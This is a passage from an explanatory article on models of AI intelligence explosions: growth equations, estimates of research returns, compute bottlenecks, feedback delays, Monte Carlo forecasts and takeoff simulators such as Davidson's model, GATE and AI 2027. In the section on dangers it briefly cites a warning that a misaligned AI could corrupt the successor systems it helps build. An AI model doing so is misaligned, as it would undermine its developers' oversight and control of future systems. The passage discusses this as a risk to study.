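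Substituting E = kA into the original equation gives A′ = cAᵖ, where the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. This is the exponent in Moravec's formula. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this exponent r, where Chan and colleagues would write 1 + λ − β. Ord's r is different from the ratio r = λ/β. That ratio and p pass 1 at the same point, but they can differ a good deal elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio is 2 and p is 1.3.

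### A singularity in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Since β is so close to 1, r and p are both about 1.39. They take from other research an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If full automation begins at that pace, the initial growth rate is (ln 2)/4.5, or 0.154 a month. With A = 1 at the start, the equation and its solution are

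A′ = 0.154 × A^1.39

A = (1 − t/16.65)^(−2.56)

where t is in months. The blow-up date is 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months.

| Month | Software quality with feedback | Speed of progress (start = 1) | Quality with a steady 4.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 26 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 380 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 4,100 | 26 | 12 |

The phrase "a 4.5-month doubling time" is ambiguous. On this curve it describes the starting pace, and the first doubling takes only 3.94 months because progress accelerates from the first day. Li and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity moves to month 19. Chan and colleagues use this second definition and find that progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, when a year's worth of improvement at the present pace would take five weeks. They use the equation only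 up to that point and regard the infinity as a sign that the equation has broken down.

The calculation assumes that AI systems do all the research, which they don't yet. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision.

### How well anyone knows r

The estimates of λ and β come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 fitted the idea production function to the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. With β held at 1.01 and the same starting pace, the model reaches the singularity after 32 months if r is 1.2 and after 7 months if r is 1.9.

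Chan and colleagues give wide 90 per cent intervals around these central values, of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, for which there is no explosion. An average across the subfields is convenient for a worked example, but it leaves out the possibility that the loop fades.

The value λ = 1.40 also looks odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as much progress, while Jones's theory limits λ to at most 1 because researchers duplicate work. With λ = 1 and β unchanged, r would be 0.99 and the explosion would disappear, though a fit with λ fixed at 1 would also change β. Solomonoff argued that the parts of one large machine would share ideas much better than separate scientists can, which would favour a λ above 1 for machines, but the historical data come from people.

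A more likely explanation is that the estimate credits researchers with progress that came from greater computing power. AI companies' computing power grew very fast in the same years, and some software ideas only help much at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore expect this problem to push estimates of r upwards. They also list reasons why r could be higher than estimated. For example, most of the data cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, and leave out later refinements. The measure of research labour could be too high or too low because it counts people who have published papers in a subfield.

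The equation may also not hold for very large increases in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. Counting half a million tokens as a researcher's daily work, they get the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low. If these replaced 2,000 people, effort would rise ten-thousandfold. Under the equation, progress would then speed up overnight by about 400,000 times with λ = 1.40, and by 100 times even with λ = 0.5. The worked example avoids these absurd jumps by assuming that the automated workforce at first does only as much as the people it replaced, so progress starts at today's pace. Economists have checked such functions against growth of a few per cent a year, but they have little idea how the functions behave with millions of new researchers.

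### Research needs computers as well

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and experiments on AI use computing power that software alone cannot supply. This matters less if careful thought can replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, a plentiful input can largely make up for a scarce one, but when σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output.

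Suppose labour and computing power count equally in research, σ is 0.5 and the supply of computers is fixed. The standard formula then makes effective research effort 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), where K is computing power and L is labour. With K = L = 1, effort is 1. A thousand times as much labour raises it to 1.998, and it approaches 2 as labour grows without limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this trade-off inside the idea production function and derive the conditions for explosive growth with a fixed stock of computers:

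- If σ is above 1, explosion requires λ > β, the same condition as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, it requires (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research. For λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, γ has to be below 0.28.
- If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

The last condition is hard to believe, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI.

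To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily use computers in place of people should respond by buying much more computing power per employee, and the strength of that response gives σ. They estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

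They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the largest current models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power. Better algorithms don't help, because they make the experiment and the full training run more efficient in the same proportion. This version gave σ = −0.10. In the theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

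The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and both are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computing power companies used for research, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. After the second regression adjusts for training compute, only the number of employees can still vary with prices, so the estimate contains very little information about experiments. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way.

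Evidence on how well small experiments predict large ones would help most. If researchers can always test ideas at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that number still doesn't grow as the software improves. To escape the bottleneck, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, but they consider the evidence mixed.

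### Linked loops in software and hardware

The supply of computing power need not stay fixed, because AI systems could also do research on chips. Better chips would run more automated researchers, which would improve both the chips and the software. Together, these two feedback loops can make progress accelerate even if each would slow down on its own.

Suppose software and hardware each have their own returns ratio, and the research workforce is proportional to software quality times hardware quality. If the ratio for software is 0.6, a 10 per cent larger workforce supports 6 per cent more software quality at a steady pace, which alone is too little to keep the loop going. If the ratio for hardware is also 0.6, hardware quality can rise by 6 per cent too. Together the two gains enlarge the workforce by about 12 per cent, more than the original 10. In this simple case, the condition for explosion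 is that the two ratios add up to more than 1.

In a 2026 paper on feedback in innovation networks, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek looked for conditions under which linked feedback loops make automated research labour and economic output grow to infinity in finite time. According to Chan and colleagues' account of the result, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. Nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest. The hardware loop also depends on manufacturing and construction, which now take years. These delays don't change whether r exceeds 1, but they greatly affect when an explosion would happen.

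### Growth that accelerates but never blows up

All these models use powers of A, and for powers the rule is simple: anything faster than exponential reaches infinity. Ord shows that the rule fails for other functions. Let A′ = f(A), where f can be any positive function. At level A, the technology needs a time of dA/f(A) to gain a further dA. The time needed to reach infinity is therefore

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

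from the starting level upwards. If this integral is finite, there is a singularity at t*, and if it is infinite there is none. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = Aᵖ, starting from 1, the integral is 1/(p − 1) whenever p is above 1, in agreement with Moravec's dates.

Now take f(A) = A log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises for ever, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is infinite. The solution is

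A = A₀^(eᵗ)

Starting from 2, the technology level passes a million after three units of time and reaches 45 digits after five. It stays finite at every date, like the technology whose doublings take 10 years, 10/2, 10/3 and so on.

Such a function could arise if A is the number of automated researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge. According to Sandberg, he reasoned that the internet's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, and he found infinite knowledge implausible.

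Only a narrow range of smooth equations produces this kind of growth. If the logarithm in A log A is raised to the power 1.01 instead of 1, the singularity returns, and no realistic measurement could detect the difference. Ord points out that the blow-up condition depends on every level of A up to infinity, so returns measured over a limited range can't show whether it holds without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee a singularity. A technology whose monthly growth rate starts at 10 per cent and rises by ten percentage points each month will outgrow any exponential but never become infinite.

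The meaning of an infinite A also depends on the measure. A machine that stops failing has an infinite mean time between failures but a reliability of 100 per cent. Ord compares this with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly. Software efficiency could likewise grow without limit while some abilities stayed out of reach. Switching between a measure and its logarithm, however, cannot create or remove a singularity, because both go to infinity on the same date.

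### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord's more damaging objection is that the smooth equations make feedback instantaneous, so an improvement speeds up research as soon as it is found. In practice, an AI system helps design a successor, which a company must train and test before it starts work. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time. If the generation time is fixed at three months, only twenty rounds fit into five years. Each round multiplies capability by a finite amount, so capability is still finite after five years, even if every round squares it. The doubling time can shrink towards zero in such a process, but the number of rounds before any date stays finite.

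Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of the successive rounds of improvement have a finite sum and capability grows without limit from round to round. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, they all finish within two years, and a gain of one point per round is enough for a singularity. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their sum is infinite, and no gain per round is large enough. How quickly the rounds shorten therefore decides whether capability becomes infinite, and the size of each improvement hardly matters.

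Improvement cycles can hardly keep getting shorter for ever. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In Ord's examples, feedback takes decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines, months for better pre-training, and seconds for an AI system that rewrites the software tools around it. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the slower ones stopped. More efficient training would shorten the cycle, and companies can also improve a model repeatedly after training. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how far either can go.

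In the seventeen-month example, the current doubling time falls below three months during the sixth month. From then on, software quality doubles in less time than a company might need to train one new model, so the smooth equation is no longer a safe approximation.

Li and colleagues, who also study random timing and uncertain r in the same loop, prove a version of the result for the idea production function. They assume that an improvement enlarges the automated workforce only after a deployment delay D, while ideas get harder to find at once:

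A′(t) = cA(t)^(1−β) × [kA(t − D)]^λ

For any fixed delay D above zero, there is no singularity, however large r is. The proof divides time into steps of length D. During the first step, the workforce depends only on software that already existed, so its size is known and finite, and A stays finite too. The workforce in the next step is therefore also finite, and the same argument applies to every later step.

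With r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a technology that has improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement about six months later, and a trillionfold improvement six months after that. Growth is much slower at first. If software quality is 1 until the start and then follows the delayed equation with the numbers from the worked example, it reaches about 5 after one year, 50 after two years and 4,700 after three. Doubling steadily every 4.5 months, it would instead reach about 6, 40 and 256.

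The theorem holds only if the delay is fixed and better software speeds up research only after this delay. It does not apply if AI systems keep shortening the delay. Even then, a singularity would require the delay to shrink to zero, so a minimum training time of even one hour would rule it out.

### What stays alarming without a singularity

Even if the equations never reach infinity, the early acceleration can still be fast and dangerous. Ord considers it plausible that automation first shortens generation times from human to machine speeds, making growth faster than exponential for a while. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would settle into a much steeper exponential, then level off as the technology approaches some ceiling. AI systems could improve enormously before that point without ever reaching a singularity.

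The danger also does not require growth to keep accelerating. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and then had no further effect, each calendar year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace. Companies would have far less time to study each system before building the next. Laws, public debate and much safety research would not automatically speed up to match, and the jumps between releases could be too large for anyone to learn from the problems of intermediate systems. Ord also warns that a single misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, might corrupt the successors it helps to build.

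Some defences depend on physical work that AI cannot speed up as easily as research. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could accelerate the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

Faster research would also widen the gap between competitors. If a company and its nearest rival both became ten times as fast, and the rival remained six calendar months behind, the company's lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace, up from six months now.

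## Turning uncertain inputs into a spread of outcomes

The seventeen-month singularity requires r to be about 1.39, but the evidence is compatible with values from well below 1 to above 3. Monte Carlo simulation deals with this uncertainty by running a model thousands of times with different inputs and collecting the results. Ulam and von Neumann developed the method at Los Alamos in the 1940s.

### Drawing, running and counting

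Modellers replace each uncertain number with a probability distribution, which gives the possible values and how likely each one is. The computer draws a value from every distribution, runs the model with those values, stores the result and starts again. If 1,500 of 10,000 runs take more than five simulated years to reach a singularity, the estimated probability of it taking that long is 15 per cent. Random drawing gives this estimate a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points. A hundred times as many runs would reduce that error to a tenth, but would not correct a badly chosen distribution.

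A very small version needs only four runs, one for each of four equally likely values of r, with the rest of the seventeen-month example unchanged.

| r | Months to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 1.90 | 7 |
| 1.40 | 16 |
| 1.20 | 32 |
| 1.01 | 643 |

The median, halfway between the two middle results, is 24 months. The average is 175 months, or more than 14 years, because one run takes over half a century. Lowering the smallest r from 1.01 to 1.001 lengthens that run to 536 years and raises the average to 135 years, but doesn't change the median. A fifth run with an r of 0.9 would never reach infinity, so the five runs would have no finite average, but their median would be 32 months.

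Averaging the inputs gives another answer. The mean of the four values of r is 1.38, and a single run with that value reaches the singularity in 17 months. An "expected date" could therefore mean 17 months, two years or 14 years, depending on how someone calculated it.

Sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs matter most. The simplest method changes one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. In the seventeen-month example, lowering r to 1.2 delays the singularity by about 15 months, while lengthening the initial doubling time from 4.5 to 6 months delays it by less than 6. The comparison depends on how far each input moves, so a modeller who tries only a narrow range for r will find that it matters little. Inputs can also reinforce each other. Making both changes together delays the singularity by 26 months, about 5 more than the sum of the separate delays.

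### The Uncertain Future

The Uncertain Future, an interactive website, was an early attempt to combine many uncertain inputs. Researchers and volunteers at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built most of it in the summer of 2008 and announced its release in December 2009.

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) wanted an alternative to the single scenarios that the best-known futurists each described, because psychologists had found that even experts place too much confidence in scenarios that are specific and easy to picture. A storyline with five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has a 33 per cent chance of happening. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users, after entering their beliefs piece by piece, found that their own estimates implied a probability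 below 50 per cent for the future they had thought of as the main one.

The website asked each user to draw separate probability distributions for inputs such as how long Moore's law would continue and how much computing power it would take to model the brain. Users also had to state the chance that human-level AI is possible and the chance of a nuclear war or another disaster that would set research back. They could include ways of making people more intelligent, such as selecting embryos over several generations in a laboratory, since more intelligent scientists might speed up AI research.

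The program combined the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net, a network of linked variables that can each change at any moment. The probability that a variable changes depends on the current state of the variables linked to it. For example, a nuclear war can make chips less likely to keep improving, which delays AI. The program produced a probability distribution over possible futures rather than a single date.

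Users who knew nothing about nuclear risk could adopt the experts' estimates displayed beside the question, but displaying them conflicted with advice elsewhere on the site. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned about anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to stay too close to any number they have just seen. It also warned that people are usually overconfident, and recommended wider distributions. It suggested answering the questionnaire again later, because averaging a person's guesses from different times can improve them.

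Rayhawk and colleagues called the site an early trial with many simplifications. Users could change the numbers but not the structure of the network, so someone who thought the developers had left out an important influence on AI couldn't add it.

### Three inputs and a ceiling

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden applied Monte Carlo simulation to the software feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begin at the point where AI systems can do all AI research. They treat three main quantities as uncertain:

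- the initial speed-up, or how many times faster software improves once AI systems take over the research: 2 to 32
- the returns ratio r at that point: 0.4 to 3.6
- the distance to the effective limits of software, or how much more efficient it can become before there is nothing left to gain: a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶

The simulation draws the initial speed-up and r from distributions that are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. About 58 per cent of the draws for r are above 1.

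No run reaches infinity, because software in this model has a ceiling and returns fall as it gets closer. Davidson and Houlden instead measure how much progress happens in a short time. They estimate a roughly 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years do. A year of progress means what better software and additional computing power together have recently achieved in a year, although all the gains in the simulation come from software. A run with r slightly below 1 can still produce more than three years of progress in less than one, because a large initial speed-up takes time to fade.

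The range for the ceiling has the weakest support. One of the two explained in an online discussion that it came from interviews, in which people guessed how far software might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, followed by comments from reviewers. He called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulated range. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

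Better knowledge of the ceiling would probably change the 20 per cent probability, for ten years of progress, more than the other headline probability. If a year of recent progress is worth roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency, three years require a factor of a thousand, which is well below even the lowest ceiling in the range. Ten years require a factor of ten billion, which exceeds a substantial share of the simulated ceilings.

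### Improvements that arrive at random

Once Davidson and Houlden's program has drawn its inputs, those inputs determine the rest of the run. Real research also depends on luck, since a good idea may come next week or next year. Li and colleagues model this luck by letting improvements arrive at random times in the feedback loop.

Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, which tends to bring the next improvement sooner. As with radioactive decay, the expected further wait for any given improvement is the same however long researchers have already waited. If every improvement doubles software quality, the waits average 4.5 months, then 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on, each about 76 per cent of the one before. The total wait averages 19 months. Any single simulated history can be much shorter or longer, mainly because of luck with the first few improvements, which have the longest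 waits.

In this model, a singularity is certain if r is above 1 and never happens if r is 1 or less, so chance affects only its date. The spread of dates depends mainly on the size of the improvements. In every row of the table, r is 1.39 and software quality initially grows at the same average logarithmic rate, so larger improvements come less often.

| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Average first wait | Average date of singularity | Middle 90 per cent of dates | Chance within a year |
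|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| 1.1 | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

When progress consists of hundreds of small steps, good and bad luck nearly cancel out, and the date stays close to the 16.65 months given by the smooth equation. The date varies much more when progress depends on a few large breakthroughs. Li and colleagues calculated the dates and probabilities from exact formulas and checked them with Monte Carlo runs in every row but the first. In that row, the chance of a singularity within a year is about one in ten trillion, so even a billion random runs would almost certainly have produced none.

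Improvements of unequal size make the date harder to predict. If every improvement doubles software quality, the standard deviation of the date is 37 per cent of its average. Li and colleagues also solve a case in which improvements vary in size and are occasionally very large. With the same average date and initial waiting time, the standard deviation rises to 49 per cent of the average.

Nobody knows which row of the table best describes AI research, because it is unclear what counts as one improvement. Li and colleagues give the example of the mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error. Either total is a reasonable starting point for counting ideas, but neither measures how much an idea affects later research.

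### Why the uncertainty does not shrink

In Li and colleagues' model, the uncertainty stays in the same proportion to the time left, right up to the event. Most forecasts improve more than this as the event approaches. For example, a traveller halfway through a journey usually knows the arrival time better than at the start, even relative to the time left.

After each improvement, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. If each improvement doubles software quality, the expected time left is always 4.22 times the current expected wait for the next doubling. There is a 90 per cent chance that the actual time left is between 2.15 and 7.10 times that wait.

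| Doublings completed | Expected wait for the next | Expected time left | Middle 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 5 | 1.2 months | 4.9 months | 2.5 to 8.3 months |
| 10 | 9 days | 1.3 months | 0.6 to 2.1 months |

The range narrows from almost two years to about six weeks, but its upper end remains 3.3 times its lower end. A month without a doubling does not reduce the expected time left, so the predicted date becomes a month later, then jumps earlier when the next doubling arrives.

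This is a problem for anyone who needs time to prepare. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the singularity. It would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. The example begins at 4.5 months, so a government that started on the first day of full automation would already have less than a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time.

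Li and colleagues prove this for an observer who knows r and the size of the improvements exactly. A real observer would know neither, but could learn something about both as progress continued. That could make forecasts more accurate, but only until the remaining uncertainty came entirely from luck.

### When r itself is uncertain

The dates in a simulation are uncertain both because breakthroughs occur at random and because their average rate, r, may be unknown. Better measurements of r could narrow the range of dates before any breakthrough happens, but even knowing r exactly wouldn't show whether the next one will take two months or nine. A simulation can include both kinds of uncertainty by drawing r once at the start of each run and then using that value to draw all the waiting times.

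To isolate the effect of not knowing r, Li and colleagues return to the smooth equation, where each r gives exactly one date. They fit a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, to one of the 90 per cent intervals for r that Chan and colleagues report, from 0.73 to 2.09. This gives a probability of 0.743 that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten.

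The 85 per cent chance of a singularity within five years of full automation applies only if r exceeds 1. In the other 26 per cent of cases, no singularity occurs. Including these as infinite waits lowers the chance to 63 per cent and raises the median wait to about 27 months.

Uncertainty about r also produces far more long waits than luck does. With r fixed at 1.39 and improvements that double software quality, the chance that luck alone delays the singularity by more than five years is about one in 7,000.

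The average wait is infinite, even among cases with r above 1. The wait is inversely proportional to how far r exceeds 1, so halving the excess from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the wait. Values just above 1 are unlikely under the chosen distribution, but each time the excess halves, the probability of falling below it only roughly halves. Each halving therefore adds about the same amount to the average, and the excess can be halved indefinitely.

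Waits of 10 to 20 years therefore have a probability of about 3.7 per cent, waits of 20 to 40 years about 1.8 per cent, and waits of 40 to 80 years about 0.9 per cent. Each band is half as likely as the one before but contains waits twice as long, so each adds about six months to the average. There are infinitely many such bands, so the sum grows without limit. Any smooth distribution that gives some weight to values of r close to 1 has the same effect.

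The average wait is infinite, so the simulated average tends to grow as more waits are simulated. An average over a thousand waits would look reasonable, but one over ten thousand would typically be about 20 months longer, and one over a hundred thousand longer again. The median and the probability of waiting more than five years would stabilize as usual, so they are better summaries. The infinite average has little practical meaning, since it depends on AI companies continuing the same research under the same equation for thousands of years.

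### Does the computer only repackage guesses?

The figure of 0.743 is the share of Li and colleagues' chosen curve that lies above 1. A sceptic could object that calculating it added nothing to what they had already assumed and taught nobody anything about AI research. Li and colleagues largely agree, describing the run as an illustration and warning that it validates neither the curve nor the interval behind it.

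The objection gets stronger when the same method is applied to the other two intervals Chan and colleagues report, which come from different subfields of AI research.

| 90 per cent interval for r | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Median wait if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 to 2.71 | 51% | 13 months |
| 0.73 to 2.09 | 74% | 17 months |
| 1.07 to 3.21 | 97% | 7 months |

The probability ranges from 50% to nearly 100%, depending on which subfield's history the interval comes from, so reporting it to three decimal places implies much more knowledge than anyone has.

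People who refuse to give numbers are still guessing. The Uncertain Future's developers defended invented probabilities by treating them as betting odds, which are implicit in how people act. Pedestrians look out for cars and not for falling anvils, although they have no statistics on anvils. A government that makes no plans for an intelligence explosion is also acting on an estimate of how likely one is.

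A simulation can show whether a person's stated guesses are consistent with one another. Suppose someone accepts the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 and the smooth equation, but puts the chance of a singularity within five years of full automation at 5 per cent. The calculation gives 63 per cent, so at least one of the three beliefs has to change, quite possibly the equation. Similarly, Rayhawk and colleagues wanted two people who disagreed about AI to use their tool to compare answers piece by piece until they found the source of the disagreement.

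A simulation also shows which guess is most worth improving. If the initial doubling time is 3 months instead of 4.5, the median wait falls from 17 months to about 12, but the chance that r exceeds 1 does not change. Measuring r is therefore more useful for finding out whether an explosion is possible than measuring the current speed of progress more precisely, even if the figure of 0.743 is wrong.

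A consistent set of beliefs can still be wrong. The results can also mislead if the program draws related inputs independently. The ratio r is λ/β, and researchers estimate both numbers from the same data, so an error that raises one may also raise the other. Suppose λ and β have central values of 1.40 and 1.01, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the program draws them independently, λ exceeds β in 82 per cent of runs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the share rises to 98 per cent. Both versions use the same ranges for λ and β, so a reader who saw only those ranges could not tell which result to expect.

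The same problem arises with inputs that seem separate. If researchers mostly duplicate one another's work, both the initial speed-up and r should be lower. Drawing the two independently produces too few runs in which both are high or both are low, so extreme outcomes look less likely than they should.

Leaving out part of the process can distort the result even more. The equation behind the probability of 0.743 has no deployment delay, and adding any fixed delay would reduce that probability to zero because it rules out a singularity. The equation also uses a power of capability, so no choice of distribution for the exponent can produce the growth Ord describes, which is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

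The model Li and colleagues use also leaves out the supply of data. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. AI systems can partly make up for the shortage by generating their own practice problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows how well this works in other fields, and no value of r in the simulation represents the possibility that it works badly.

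A program can draw equations at random as well as numbers. If it uses the delayed equation in half of its runs, the chance of a singularity falls to 37 per cent. But somebody has to choose that proportion, with even less evidence than there is for r, and an equation that nobody has thought of gets no weight.

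## Large simulations of the path from present AI to superintelligence

The Monte Carlo runs of the software feedback loop begin on the day AI systems take over all AI research. That date is unknown, and it depends on things the feedback equation leaves out, such as how fast companies buy chips and how much of the research today's systems can already do. Since 2023, several groups have built larger simulators that start from present data and run through full automation to superintelligence. These simulators link several equations, using the output of one as an input to the next.

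### How the equations fit together

Most of these simulators measure progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. One equation uses effective compute to calculate the share of research tasks that AI can do. Another uses that share to calculate the speed of research, which determines how fast software efficiency rises in the next time step.

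For example, if AI can do 20 per cent of research tasks today and every tenfold rise in effective compute adds another 20 percentage points, full automation needs a ten-thousandfold rise. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and reaches that level after 3.7 years.

Automation can also speed up the research itself. If AI does its share of the tasks in almost no time and people still have to do the rest, a project that would take a year without AI takes 1 − f years, where f is the automated share. Raising f from 20 to 60 per cent cuts the time from 0.8 to 0.4 years, so research goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent, it goes eight times as fast as at 20 per cent. If software progress speeds up by the same factor, full automation arrives after 2.3 years instead of 3.7. The automated share takes 1.6 years to rise from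 20 to 60 per cent, then nine months to reach 100 per cent.

The example assumes that doubling the speed of research permanently doubles the growth rate of software efficiency, which is a mistake because ideas get harder to find. The same mistake affected a much better-known model.

### Davidson's gap between partial and full automation

Tom Davidson built a full model of this kind in 2023 for Open Philanthropy. He started from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain. Cotra's report gave a date for advanced AI but did not include AI speeding up its own development, so Davidson added that feedback.

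His central quantity was the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks and AI that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of about ten thousand. Three feedback loops help close this gap. Useful AI attracts more investment in chips, automated research improves the chips, and it also improves the software. Research effort has diminishing returns, as in the idea production function.

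The speed of takeoff depends heavily on the size of the gap, which is a matter of judgement. In the small example above, crossing time is proportional to the number of tenfold steps, so a hundredfold gap takes 1.2 years and a millionfold gap takes 3.5 years. No experiment has measured how much more effective compute the last tasks need than the first ones.

Accounts differ on the date Davidson's model gave. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a shift in the median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a forecasting group's later simulator, gives 2040 for the settings Davidson chose. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. When other people put the newer figures into his model without changing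 its equations, the median moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, released its GATE model in 2025. GATE treats computing power much as Davidson's model does but models the economy in more detail. In its AI development module, spending on chips and research raises effective compute. An automation module converts effective compute into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. The economic module calculates total output and divides it between consumption and new investment, some of which buys more chips.

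An idealised decision-maker, who foresees how the simulated economy will develop, chooses that division to get the most benefit from consumption over time. If full automation is coming, the decision-maker will spend heavily on chips years in advance. Real investors lack this foresight, so the simulated spending can be far above what companies would risk. GATE limits this early spending by making very rapid investment more expensive.

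Automation has a larger effect on output when people can move to the tasks that remain. If all tasks are needed in fixed proportions and AI does half of them at almost no cost, the same workforce can move to the other half and produce twice as much. If AI does 90 per cent, the workforce can produce ten times as much. GATE allows some substitution between tasks and requires enough chips to run the AI workers, so its results do not follow this formula.

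GATE's median settings produce AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. The model is most useful for seeing how investment, automation and growth affect one another, and Epoch AI did not offer it as a precise forecast. It is weaker on the last stage of a singularity scenario, after AI research is fully automated. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim to model progress in this stage well.

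### The calculations behind AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of the following few years, with the calculations behind its dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues treated 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, although their median estimates were later. They used one model for the time until AI could take over coding and another for what would happen afterwards.

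The timelines model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizon. It estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need, the number of doublings required to reach it, and how long each doubling would take. The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", first forecast when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, then added the estimated time needed to close the remaining gaps between that test and real work.

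The takeoff model started from the superhuman coder and went through a series of more capable systems. For each gap between successive systems, the forecasters estimated how long people alone would take to cross it and how much AI would speed them up. If people alone would need four years, and the speed-up rises smoothly from 5 times at the start of the gap to 25 times at the end, the crossing takes a little under five months. Nobody has observed people crossing such a gap, so the four years and both speed-ups would be guesses.

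With the time-horizon method and median settings, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 if the horizon grew superexponentially and 20 months later, in September 2028, if it grew exponentially.

### titotal's objections

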